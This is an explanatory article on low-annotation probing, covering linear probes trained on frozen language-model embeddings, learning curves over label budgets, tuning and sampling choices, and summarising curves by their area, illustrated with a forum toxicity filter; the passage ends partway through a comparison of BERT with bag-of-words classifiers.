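# Low-annotation probing: measuring frozen language-model embeddings with learning curves

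## Frozen embeddings, linear probes and learning curves

Low-annotation probing measures how easily a simple classifier can learn a given label from the vectors that a language model produces. An experimenter leaves the language model unchanged, trains the classifier on a small number of labelled texts, tests it on other texts, and then repeats the process with more labels. Plotting test performance against the number of labels gives a learning curve. The method is a form of probing, which researchers in natural language processing have used since about 2016 to study what information is available in a neural network's internal vectors.

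Suppose a new internet forum needs a filter for toxic comments. Its moderators have labelled a hundred comments as toxic or not toxic, and they can choose between two language models for turning comments into vectors. *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni, 2025) uses almost the same case, comparing a general-purpose model with one trained on the forum's own posts. Low-annotation probing measures only how easily a classifier can learn the toxicity label from each model's embeddings.

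### From a comment to one vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which recalculates every token's vector using the other tokens' vectors. As a result, "trash" has a different vector in "take out the trash" than in "you are trash". For a comment of twenty tokens, the last layer outputs twenty vectors. Each vector contains 768 numbers in the base version of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that much of the probing literature studies.

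A simple classifier needs an input of fixed size, and comments vary in length. The usual remedy is to average the token vectors h₁ to h_T:

x = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni average the last layer in this way, and *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) does the same at each of a model's twelve layers. Another option is to keep only the last token's vector. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its example for transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Either way, the resulting single vector x is the embedding of the comment. The experimenter measures the pooling rule along with the model, since applying two rules to the same model yields two embeddings and possibly two different curves.

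Freezing the model means keeping its weights, the numbers adjusted during its own training, fixed while the classifier learns. The experimenter can therefore compute each comment's embedding once and store it. More importantly, training on the hundred labels cannot change the embeddings. If both candidates get the same labels, the same kind of classifier and the same test comments, only their embeddings differ.

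### The linear probe

The classifier on top is a linear probe. For the forum it turns an embedding x into a probability that the comment is toxic (y = 1):

p(y = 1 | x) = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w contains one weight for each number in the embedding, and b is a constant, so a probe on BERT has 769 numbers to learn. The probe multiplies each component of x by its weight, then adds up the results and b. The sigmoid converts a total of 0 to a probability of 0.5 and a total of 2 to about 0.88. The points where the total is 0 form a flat boundary in the embedding space that separates "toxic" from "not toxic". With more than two classes, a matrix of weights replaces w and the softmax function replaces the sigmoid.

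Training looks for the w and b that minimise

J(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the n labelled comments and measures log loss. A toxic comment to which the probe assigns 0.88 adds 0.13 to the sum, while a harmless comment with the same 0.88 adds 2.13, so log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. The last term, the L2 penalty, is the sum of the squared weights times a constant λ that the experimenter must choose. Language researchers often call this classifier a maximum-entropy or MaxEnt classifier; elsewhere it is called L2-regularised logistic regression.

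The penalty matters when there are only a hundred labels. Unless the points are specially arranged, a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can split a hundred of them in any way, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training comments is therefore uninformative. Without the penalty, the loss has no minimum, because increasing the weights can always lower it further; the penalty creates a minimum by favouring small weights. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) points out that the problem is also convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

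A linear probe is a weak classifier, but it is useful here because it measures how easily a linear rule can use the information in an embedding. The model computes the embedding from the text alone, so the embedding cannot contain more information about toxicity than the text does. Alain and Bengio make this point with the data processing inequality, which holds that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. A network can still rearrange the information so that a linear rule can use it. When Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the raw input to 0.31 at the deepest layer they list, even though the network had added no information about what was in the picture. A large neural network used as the probe could do much of this rearranging itself, so its score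 would reveal less about the embedding.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The obvious way to choose between the forum's two embeddings is to take a big public collection of labelled comments, train a probe on each embedding, and compare the accuracies. Here are some invented results, on a test set in which half the comments are toxic:

| Labelled comments for training | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
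|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding A | 82% | 85% | 88% | 91% |
| Embedding B | 66% | 76% | 85% | 91% |

The embeddings score the same with 20,000 labels, but differ by sixteen points with the hundred labels the forum has. One possible explanation is that the signs of toxicity are scattered in B as many faint differences, which a probe can still pick out from the noise with 20,000 examples but mostly cannot with a hundred.

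The number of labelled examples available to the probe, including any that the experimenter spends on tuning it, is the label budget, n. The learning curve gives test performance as a function of n. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it as an expectation over training sets, which for a probe amounts to

C(n) = E[performance on new examples of a probe trained on n random labelled examples]

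The expectation matters because a single draw of a hundred comments can be lucky or unlucky. In practice experimenters average over several draws.

Two learning curves may also cross. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees on 36 datasets in which the curves crossed in 15, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones. Low-annotation probing varies the embedding instead of the classifier, but a claim that one embedding is better than another is still incomplete without a label budget. Curves also don't always rise smoothly. In *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves for tabular data, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) classed about 5% of the logistic regression curves as ill-behaved, meaning that more data at some point made performance worse or that the gains did not taper off as expected.

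### Two other curves with the same name

The term "learning curve" also refers to other plots in machine learning, and all of them appear in the probing literature. The most common alternative shows a model's performance against training steps on a fixed dataset. Viering and Loog reserve the term "training curve" for it, and Yan and colleagues call it "epoch-wise", as distinct from "sample-wise" curves, which show performance against training-set size. Probe performance can be plotted either way. Chou and colleagues fit a regularised linear probe to a network at successive points in its training to see how its representation develops separately from its final layer. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni likewise plot low-annotation probing scores against steps of pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a language model learns from unlabelled text. Each point comes from a different snapshot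 of the model, frozen for the measurement.

A learning curve can also plot performance against the amount of pre-training text. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) probed versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, pre-trained on between one million and about 30 billion words. They estimated that fewer than 20 million words were enough for 90% of the attainable improvement in their overall score for classifier probes. Those words were unlabelled, so the figure doesn't indicate how many comments the forum should annotate. The moderators can label more comments, but whoever builds the model decides how much text to use for pre-training.

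### Fine-tuning and examples in a prompt

A developer with a hundred labels could also fine-tune the language model, which means training its own weights further on the labelled comments. This changes the embedding as well as the classifier, so a model fine-tuned on a hundred labels differs from one fine-tuned on a thousand. Probing and fine-tuning can give very different scores. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) reports 69.9 for a linear probe on the last layer and 86.1 for full fine-tuning. On SUBJ, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, the scores are 90.8 and 93.6. Fine-tuning does not always score higher. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* used small neural networks as probes and picked the best layer. On English questions, the frozen model reached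 97.3% and the fine-tuned one 91.8%, while on Korean the frozen model reached 76.4% and the fine-tuned one 91.1%. If the forum's developers intend to fine-tune, a ranking of frozen embeddings is a doubtful guide to which model they should pick.

An alternative is in-context learning, which puts the labelled comments into a prompt, followed by a new comment for the model to classify. The model's weights stay frozen, but there is no separate classifier, and the prompt usually contains the word "toxic", which the model learned a good deal about in pre-training. A probe's labels are only ones and zeros. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three prompted language models with classifiers trained on the same examples, over six datasets. When the examples were relevant to the text being classified, the prompted models behaved much like the classifiers. On average, they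 were closer to a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, than to logistic regression. When the examples were less relevant, the prompted models did better than the classifiers, probably because they could use what they had learned in pre-training. A good result from a prompt therefore reflects both the examples and the model's pre-training.

The methods also differ in running time. In the timings from *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026), classifiers on frozen embeddings finished in well under a tenth of a second on an ordinary CPU, while fine-tuning took several seconds on a GPU and in-context learning took 49 seconds on average. These differences add up because a learning curve requires many separate runs. Ten label budgets with five repetitions each require fifty runs for a single embedding and task, which is still quick with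 logistic regression but slow with fine-tuning or in-context learning.

### Where the method and its name come from

Probing in its present form dates from 2016. That August, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, trained logistic regression on three kinds of sentence embedding, with 1,000 training sentences and 500 test sentences per task. Classifiers detected the word "school" with 100% accuracy from all three embeddings. In telling whether the school was doing something or having something done to it, they scored about 48%, no better than guessing, with the two embeddings that average word vectors, and 91% with the third, Skip-Thought. The same month, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether classifiers could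 recover a sentence's length, words and word order from its vector, drawing their training examples from 150,000 sentences. Alain and Bengio followed in October with linear classifier "probes" for image networks, which they compared to thermometers because they take a reading without influencing what they measure. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, assembled ten probing tasks with 100,000 training sentences each.

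Training sets of that size were practical because a program can generate the labels by counting the words in a sentence or parsing its grammar. To label toxicity, somebody has to read the comments. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) treats the size of the probe's training set as a design question because annotation is a serious obstacle in languages with few resources. Automatic annotation has reduced the problem but not removed it. For *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026), the researchers used ChatGPT to propose labels for 5,088 tokens of fiction, then checked every label by hand.

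Probing studies gradually adopted learning curves over label budgets. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) credits Yogatama and colleagues (2019) with using them earlier to evaluate how quickly a model learns a new task. In *Analyzing Text Representations by Measuring Task Alignment*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez, Primadhanty and colleagues (2023) trained L2-regularised linear classifiers on 100 to 1,000 labels, plotted the curve, and called the result few-shot performance. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni introduced the name "low-annotation probing" in May 2025. They applied the same range of budgets, in steps of 100, to BERT models with different pre-training texts, to test whether an embedding has the kind of structure that makes it possible to learn from few samples. Other studies use much the same procedure under different names. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which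 studies features that a second network extracts from a language model's vectors, calls it classification with limited labels and starts from a single labelled document per class.

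## How a low-annotation learning curve is produced

An experimenter who wants the forum's learning curve needs far more labelled comments than the forum has. The experiment imitates many teams of moderators who each begin with a different hundred labels, so it needs a large labelled pool to draw from. The clearest description of the procedure comes from Gonzalez-Gutierrez, Primadhanty and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-tuning a Classifier Help in Low-budget Scenarios?* For one embedding and one task, it runs as follows:

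1. Compute the embedding of every comment once, with a fixed layer and a fixed pooling rule.
2. Set a test set aside and leave it unchanged throughout.
3. Draw 100 of the remaining comments at random and reveal their labels.
4. Split the labelled comments into five equal folds. For each candidate value of the penalty λ, train a probe on four folds and score it on the fifth, rotating until each fold has had its turn. Keep the λ with the best average score.
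5. Train a new probe on all the labelled comments with that λ, and score it on the test set.
6. Add 100 more random comments to the ones already drawn and go back to step 4, stopping after n = 1,000.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with other random draws, five in all, and average the scores at each n.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues used the same tuning and repetition procedure in their 2023 study of task alignment, and Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni again used five seeds in 2025. With ten candidate values of λ, producing one curve requires fitting 2,550 logistic regressions.

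Researchers also choose the range of budgets to test. In *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*, Buckmann and Hill (2024) trained the same kind of probe on embeddings from Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, for 17 sentence-classification tasks. Mean accuracy rose from 0.69 with 10 labels, their smallest budget, to 0.80 with 100, and then only to 0.83 with 400, so a curve that began at 100 labels would have missed most of the rise.

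### Choosing the layer and the pooling rule

Instead of averaging the token vectors, experimenters often use the vector of BERT's CLS token, a marker at the start of every text. BERT was originally trained to use this vector for a sentence-level task. The vector can represent the whole text because each token in BERT can draw on the tokens both before and after it. In a left-to-right model, such as Llama, a token can draw only on earlier ones, so the vector of a marker at the start would contain nothing about the comment. Experimenters often use the last token's vector for these models because only that token can draw on the whole text.

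Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni compared eight combinations of layer and pooling. The table shows their results for the standard BERT model as the area under the learning curve (ALC), which is roughly the average score over the ten budgets. Scores are percentages, using accuracy for the two sentiment tasks and F1 (explained below) for the two toxicity tasks. Each cell gives the score for mean pooling, then the score for the CLS token.

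| Layer | IMDb film reviews | Sentiment140 tweets | Wiki Toxic | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 81.4 / 78.5 | 71.8 / 71.0 | 50.1 / 48.2 | 23.6 / 19.6 |
| Second-to-last | 81.2 / 77.1 | 72.5 / 69.4 | 50.1 / 46.6 | 23.1 / 17.5 |
| Last four, joined end to end | 82.1 / 78.7 | 73.6 / 71.9 | 51.4 / 48.1 | 23.9 / 17.9 |
| All twelve, averaged | 80.2 / 76.6 | 71.0 / 69.2 | 52.6 / 48.5 | 24.6 / 19.4 |

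Mean pooling scores higher in all sixteen comparisons, by 0.9 to 6 points. With mean pooling, the choice of layer changes the score by at most 2.6 points, and no single choice is best on every task. Joining four layers does well on sentiment, but it gives the probe 3,072 numbers per text instead of 768.

The choice of pooling can change the conclusion of a comparison between models. When Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni continued BERT's pre-training on the IMDb reviews, the last layer's CLS token overtook mean pooling on the IMDb task, scoring 89.4 against 87.1. The extra pre-training raised the score by almost 11 points with the CLS token but by less than 6 with mean pooling.

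Comparing figures across studies is even riskier. For mean pooling on BERT's second-to-last layer, over the same ten budgets, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues reported an ALC of 0.79 on Sentiment140 and 0.32 on Civil Comments in 2024. The 2025 figures for the same layer and pooling are 0.73 and 0.23. The difference could come from the test sets, the text cleaning, or the way the area was computed. Although both studies come from one research group, the gap between them is larger than any effect of the layer in the table, so a fair comparison of two embeddings has to test both in the same run of the protocol.

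For larger language models, the layer seems to matter more. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) scored every layer of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The models included BERT, two left-to-right transformers (Pythia and Llama 3) and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had found that the best intermediate layer improved average accuracy by at least 2% in three models. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the pre-training task, which in a left-to-right model is predicting the next token. Their image results fit this explanation, since a vision transformer that predicts the next patch of an image peaked in the middle, while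 four with other training objectives improved all the way to the last layers.

These results justify trying a middle layer, but they probably overstate what the forum would gain. Only ten of the 32 tasks are ordinary classification; the others include clustering and judging sentence similarity. Also, if an experimenter scores 24 layers on the test set and reports the best, some of that layer's lead is luck, and the moderators could not have found it without the test labels. In a fair protocol, the experimenter fixes the layer in advance or chooses it, like λ, by cross-validation within the annotation budget.

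Any text added around the comment is also part of the embedding's definition, along with the layer and the pooling rule. Buckmann and Hill put each sentence inside a prompt that described the task and asked for the answer, then took the final-layer vector from which the model would predict its reply. They tried several wordings on two datasets. With small training sets, prompts with few or no instructions lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2, whereas differently worded prompts with complete instructions stayed within about 0.05 of each other. With two dedicated embedding models, adding the prompt did not help and often hurt. A prompt also adds information that the labels did not supply, because it describes what to look for.

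### Drawing the training sets

In the Barcelona design, each training set contains the previous one, so the 300 comments at the third point include the 200 at the second. This matches how annotation proceeds, since moderators who label another hundred comments keep the first hundred. It also makes each curve smoother, because neighbouring points share most of their data. However, an unlucky first hundred stays in the training set up to n = 1,000, where it still makes up a tenth of the data. Drawing a fresh set at every budget would avoid this and, with enough repetitions, lead to the same average curve, but the individual curves would be more jagged.

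A more important choice is whether to draw comments at random or draw the same number from each class. Random sampling measures how well the filter works after moderators have labelled n comments as they arrive. Balanced sampling measures how well it works with a set number of examples of each class, but leaves out the work of finding them. If 8% of the forum's comments are toxic, moderators would have to read about 625 comments on average to find the 50 toxic ones needed for a balanced training set of 100.

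Balanced training also distorts the probe's probabilities. A probe trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments gives a 0.5 probability of toxicity to a comment whose embedding favours neither class. On the forum, where 8% of comments are toxic, the right probability is 0.08. Unless the experimenter corrects the constant b, the probe will flag too many harmless comments as toxic. Balanced sampling still suits tests of whether an embedding separates two classes when examples of both are plentiful, as long as the report gives the budget per class and does not present the result as a measure of annotation effort.

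A compromise is to sample at random but reject draws that contain too few examples of a class. In one experiment, Buckmann and Hill required at least two examples of each class. In a task with 8% positives and 100 labels, this rule rejects only about one draw in 400. With ten labels, it would reject 81% of draws, and the remaining draws would contain 2.25 positives on average instead of 0.8, so the results would in effect be for a task with 22% positives.

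Many embedding benchmarks use balanced sampling at a single small budget. By default, MTEB's public code draws eight texts per class, trains logistic regression on them, and averages the test score over ten draws, though individual tasks can set other numbers. *MMTEB* (2025) expanded the collection to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages, and small training sets reduce the computation needed at that scale. The resulting score is one point on a learning curve, and its position on the curve depends on the number of classes. Eight texts per class gives 16 labels for a two-class toxicity filter but 616 for Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries in 77 categories. An average over such tasks therefore mixes very different label budgets.

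### Tuning the penalty inside the budget

Choosing a good λ takes labels, and these count towards the budget. Suppose an experimenter trains on 100 comments but picks λ by checking each candidate on 2,000 more. The result appears on the curve at n = 100, although the procedure used 2,100 labels. Moderators who had only 100 labels could not reproduce it. If they had 2,100, they would do better to train on most of them. Leaving the extra labels out of the count can also favour one embedding over another, because an embedding that works only with a carefully chosen λ benefits more from them.

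Five-fold cross-validation keeps the tuning within the annotation budget. At n = 100, the experimenter trains each trial probe on 80 comments and validates it on the other 20, rotating the folds so that every comment is used for validation. The experimenter then discards the trial probes and trains the final probe on all 100 comments. This retraining matters most at small n, where permanently setting aside a fifth of the labels would hurt performance most. Selecting λ with 80 examples and using it with 100 creates a slight mismatch, but this usually does little harm.

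With rare classes, this procedure can break down. Take a task with 8% positives, the share of toxic comments in Civil Comments. The number of toxic comments in a random hundred, X, has a binomial distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.7. The probability of getting fewer than five is

P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.08ᵏ × 0.92¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ for k = 0 to 4 ≈ 0.09

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k comments from 100. In about 9% of draws, then, there are not enough toxic comments to put one in each of the five folds, however the experimenter arranges them. Ordinary random folds run into trouble much more often. Even with exactly eight toxic comments, a random split into five folds of 20 leaves at least one fold without any about 65% of the time.

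A fold with no toxic comments cannot be used to measure how well a probe finds them. If the experimenter tunes for F1, a probe that flags any comment in that fold scores zero, and the score is undefined for a probe that flags none. The experimenter then has to choose λ using the remaining folds, with perhaps two or three toxic comments in each. Stratified folds, which spread each class as evenly as possible, solve the problem when there are at least five toxic comments. The experimenter can also pool the predictions from all five folds and compute a single F1 score. Tuning is least reliable at the small budgets the method was designed to study. By n = 1,000, a fold contains 16 toxic comments on average and the problem has largely gone.

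Tuning the penalty may be unnecessary. Buckmann and Hill varied it over a wide range with 10 and with 100 training examples, and found that it had little effect on accuracy. The weakest penalty they tried gave the most accurate probes, so they used it by default and needed no labels to choose it. Their finding applies to one large model's embeddings, and mostly to tasks where no class is very rare. On other embeddings, a weakly penalised probe can get worse as the number of training examples approaches the embedding's dimension, and BERT's dimension of 768 is within the usual range of label budgets.

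Log loss can be sensitive to λ even when accuracy is not. Doubling all the weights and the constant b leaves every comment on the same side of the boundary, so accuracy stays the same, but it makes every probability more extreme, which greatly increases the log loss from confident mistakes. An experimenter who plots log loss therefore has more reason to tune λ than one who plots accuracy.

### Scoring on the test set

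The test labels do not count towards the budget, because they belong to the measurement and no probe learns from them. All three Barcelona studies use accuracy for tasks with balanced classes. On a task with 8% positives accuracy would mislead, since a filter that calls every comment harmless would be 92% accurate. For the imbalanced two-class tasks the studies therefore report F1 of the target class:

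F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of toxic comments the probe catches, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of harmless comments it wrongly flags. The filter that labels every comment harmless now scores zero because it catches no toxic comments.

F1 depends heavily on how common the target class is. A probe that catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.80 on a test set that is half toxic. With the same embedding and boundary, its F1 is only 0.39 on a set of 1,000 comments with 80 toxic ones, because it catches 64, misses 16 and wrongly flags 184. So the scores of about 0.24 on Civil Comments in the table do not mean that BERT's embeddings are three times worse there than on tweets. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues report that random guessing scores 0.14 on Civil Comments and 0.50 on the balanced tasks.

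F1 also depends on a threshold. By default, the probe flags a comment when its predicted probability of toxicity exceeds 0.5. A probe trained on a hundred comments, eight of them toxic, may rarely predict a probability that high, which would make its F1 low even if it ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) avoided F1 for their task-alignment score partly because they would have had to validate thresholds. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. Reporting this area alongside F1 in a learning curve would show whether extra labels improve the ranking or mainly move the probabilities past 0.5.

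Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni report accuracy for tasks with more than two classes, even when the classes are unequal in size. Their hardest case is Ohsumed, a set of medical abstracts in 23 topics. A hundred random abstracts contain about four per topic on average, so a rare topic may be missing from the training set, and the probe then cannot predict it. If the topic is also rare in the test set, this failure barely lowers accuracy. F1 averaged over the classes would give each topic equal weight.

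### How much of a difference is noise

Every point on the curve depends partly on which comments happened to be chosen for training and which for testing. Repeating the experiment with new training draws reduces only the error from the choice of training comments.

Five repetitions still leave considerable uncertainty in the mean accuracy. If accuracy at n = 100 varies between draws with a standard deviation of 3 points, the mean of five draws has a standard error of 1.3 points. Because five values also give a poor estimate of the spread, the 95% interval extends about 3.7 points each way. With 50 draws, it extends about 0.9 points each way. Buckmann and Hill used 50 repetitions for their learning curves and drew a new test set each time, a random fifth of the data, so their results do not depend on one particular split.

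The test set matters most when it is small. Sentiment140 has 1.6 million tweets for training but only 498 for testing. BERT's accuracy there is about 0.72, which gives a standard error of

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 498) ≈ 0.020

or a 95% interval of about 4 points each way. It is tempting to think that a summary of ten budgets must be more precise than a single point. If the ten errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of only 0.006. But all ten points use the same 498 tweets, and a sarcastic tweet that fools the probe at n = 300 will probably fool it at n = 400 too. If ρ is the correlation between being right about a tweet at one budget and at another, the standard error of the average is roughly

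0.020 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/10)

With ρ = 0.7, an invented but plausible value, this comes to 0.017. More budgets or more training draws would not bring it close to zero. The Civil Comments test set, by contrast, contains 97,000 comments, nearly 8,000 of them toxic, so the choice of training comments is likely to be the main source of error there.

Comparisons between embeddings can be more precise than the individual scores. If both candidates get the same training comments, folds and test comments, much of the random variation affects both scores equally and cancels in the difference. On 498 tweets, the difference between two independent accuracies of 0.72 would have a standard error of 0.028. In a paired comparison, only the tweets that exactly one probe gets right contribute to the difference. If these are 15% of the test set, the standard error falls to about 0.017. In the table above, joining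 BERT's last four layers beats the last layer alone by 1.7 points on Sentiment140 with mean pooling. If the 15% figure holds there, the lead is about one standard error, which is too small to establish that joining the layers helps on tweets in general.

An experimenter can put an interval around the difference between the areas under two whole curves with the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. The experimenter first records whether each probe was right about each test comment, for every embedding, budget and training draw. They then pick training draws at random with replacement, keeping all ten budgets of a draw together, and do the same with the test comments, using the same selection for both embeddings at every budget. They compute two new curves from the resampled results and take the difference between their areas. After several thousand rounds, the middle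 95% of those differences gives the interval. Resampling each budget separately would treat the ten points as independent and make the interval too narrow. With only five training draws, the bootstrap is crude, since there are just 126 distinct combinations of draws, and it tends to underestimate the spread.

A forum's moderators will label only one set of comments, and their filter may do better or worse than the average at that budget. The spread of individual draws is more useful for judging this than an interval around the average curve. Buckmann and Hill measured that spread when they compared their probe with GPT-4, then a leading model, which classified the same texts without any examples. For each task, they drew 250 sets of up to 400 labelled texts, used cross-validation to train and test the probe within each set, and scored GPT-4 on the same texts. They declared a winner when the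 5th and 95th percentiles of the differences were on the same side of zero. GPT-4 won at some budget in three of the 17 tasks. By the largest budget the probe was ahead in seven, and in the others a single set of labels was not enough to reliably identify the better classifier.

Moderators who want to check their own filter face the same problem, because they have no large test set. Buckmann and Hill calculate that if a classifier gets 75% of 100 labelled texts right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is 17 points wide. The interval is 36 points wide with 25 texts and still 11 points wide with 250.

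## The area under the learning curve as a summary

When Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni compared eight combinations of layer and pooling on four tasks, each BERT model gave them 32 learning curves with ten points apiece. To rank embeddings on that scale, experimenters reduce each curve to the area under it. The usual method is the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines, adds up the strips underneath, and divides by the width of the budget range:

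ALC = [ Σ (nₖ₊₁ − nₖ) × (sₖ + sₖ₊₁)/2 ] / (n_K − n₁)

Here sₖ is the test score at budget nₖ, and the sum runs over the K − 1 gaps between neighbouring budgets. Dividing by the width of the budget range makes the result a weighted average of the scores, on the same scale as the scores. The weight of an inner budget is half the distance between its two neighbours, divided by the width of the range. The first and last budgets have only one neighbour, so their weights use half the distance to that neighbour. With budgets from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100, the eight inner budgets each have a weight of 1/9 and the two end budgets each have a weight of 1/18.

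The Barcelona studies of 2023 and 2024 report ALC values without giving a formula, but the values leave few possibilities. In 2024, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues reported 0.84 for BERT embeddings on IMDb. An undivided area would be in the hundreds. If they had divided the area by the largest budget, 1,000, instead of by the width of 900, the average accuracy would have to be 0.93, but the same classifier reached only 0.89 with all the training labels. So 0.84 is almost certainly an average of the ten accuracies. They may have used a plain average instead of the trapezoid rule, but the two methods differ by only 0.003 on an invented curve that rises from 0.75 to 0.87 with a plain average of 0.84. That is far too small to explain the gap of 0.06 to 0.09 between the 2024 and 2025 figures for the same embedding.

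### Is the area steadier than a single point?

In the 2023 study, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues needed one number per embedding and task so that they could correlate learning performance with another property of the embeddings. They say in a footnote that they could have used performance at a single annotation budget, but argue that the area under the learning curve is more robust and makes the analysis more concise.

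Robustness is harder to judge. Averaging ten scores removes noise only to the extent that the ten errors differ, and the nested training sets of the Barcelona design give them much in common. A rough model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose each labelled comment pushes the score up or down a little, and the error at budget n is the average push of the n comments drawn so far. The standard deviation then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If it is 3 points at n = 100, it is 1.2 points at n = 600, and the standard deviation of the whole area also works out at 1.2 points. On this model the area is much steadier than the score at the smallest budget, but no steadier than the score at n = 600 alone. Drawing a fresh training set at every budget would reduce the area's standard deviation to about 0.5 points. (Neither figure includes the error from the choice of test comments.)

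A better argument for the area is that it prevents an experimenter from picking the budget after seeing the results. When two curves cross, each embedding looks better at some budgets, so the choice of budget can decide the winner. The experimenter still has to choose a range of budgets and an axis scale, and these choices can also decide the winner.

### How the range and the axis decide the winner

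Suppose an experimenter tests two embeddings for the forum at four budgets, each double the one before. The scores are invented. The last two rows give each budget's weight in the ALC when the horizontal axis is linear and when it is logarithmic.

| Labels | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding A | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Embedding B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Weight, linear axis | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
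| Weight, logarithmic axis | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

On a linear axis, the stretch from 400 to 800 labels is four times as wide as the one from 100 to 200. The three strips under A's curve have areas of 100 × 0.72, 200 × 0.75 and 400 × 0.765, which add up to 528. Dividing by the total width of 700 gives 0.754. The same calculation for B gives 0.771, so B ranks higher.

For a logarithmic axis, the experimenter replaces every n in the formula with log n. The base of the logarithm cancels out. Every doubling has the same width, so the ALC is the average of the three strip heights. A scores (0.72 + 0.75 + 0.765)/3 = 0.745, higher than B's 0.737. A also scores higher on the linear axis if the experiment stops at 400 labels, by 0.740 to 0.713. If straight lines connect the points, the two linear areas are equal when the range ends at 600 labels.

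All of these calculations are correct, but they weight label budgets differently. An ALC on a linear axis is the expected score for a team whose budget is equally likely to be any number in the range, so half of such teams would have more than 450 labels. On a logarithmic axis, the budget is equally likely to fall in each doubling, and half of the teams would have fewer than 283 labels. Choosing a range and an axis therefore means choosing which budgets matter. The forum's moderators have a hundred labels, so A is ten points better for them regardless of the areas, but B is the better choice if they are sure to go on to 800.

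A plain average of the scores doesn't avoid the choice. In the example it favours A, by 0.7425 to 0.7325, because giving equal weight to budgets that double each time is similar to using a logarithmic axis. In general, averaging scores from many small budgets and few large ones gives most of the weight to the small budgets.

The two axes are also sensitive to different ends of the range. If an experimenter extends a range of 100 to 1,000 labels down to 10, the added part takes up 9% of the new range on a linear axis and half of it on a logarithmic axis. Buckmann and Hill's probes gained 11 points of accuracy between 10 and 100 labels, so this extension could change a logarithmic ALC considerably. On a linear axis, the choice of largest budget matters most, and it often depends only on how much labelled data was available.

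If one embedding scores higher at every budget, it has the larger area under any set of positive weights, on either axis and over any part of the range. These choices can change which embedding has the larger area only if the curves cross, as they do in the example at about 300 labels. An experimenter should therefore look for a crossing before comparing areas, both inside the range and, where data allow, beyond it.

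### BERT embeddings against a bag of words

The range matters in a 2024 study by Gonzalez-Gutierrez and colleagues. BERT's success with few labels could come from what it learned in pre-training or from the power of a large network as a classifier. To separate these possible reasons, they tested a linear classifier and the full BERT network, each with and without pre-training.

For the linear classifier without pre-training, they used a bag of n-grams, which represents a text by counting its words and short phrases. With pre-training, they used a linear probe on BERT's frozen embeddings, mean-pooled from the second-to-last layer. For the full network, they trained BERT from random weights in the version without pre-training and fine-tuned all layers of the pre-trained model in the other. They followed the protocol described earlier for budgets of 100 to 1,000, and also trained each classifier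 on all the available training data. Each cell below gives the ALC, then the score with all labels. As before, the sentiment scores are accuracies and the toxicity scores are F1.

| Task | N-grams, linear | BERT embeddings, linear | BERT from random weights | BERT fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.75 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.87 / 0.93 |
| Sentiment140 | 0.58 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.86 |
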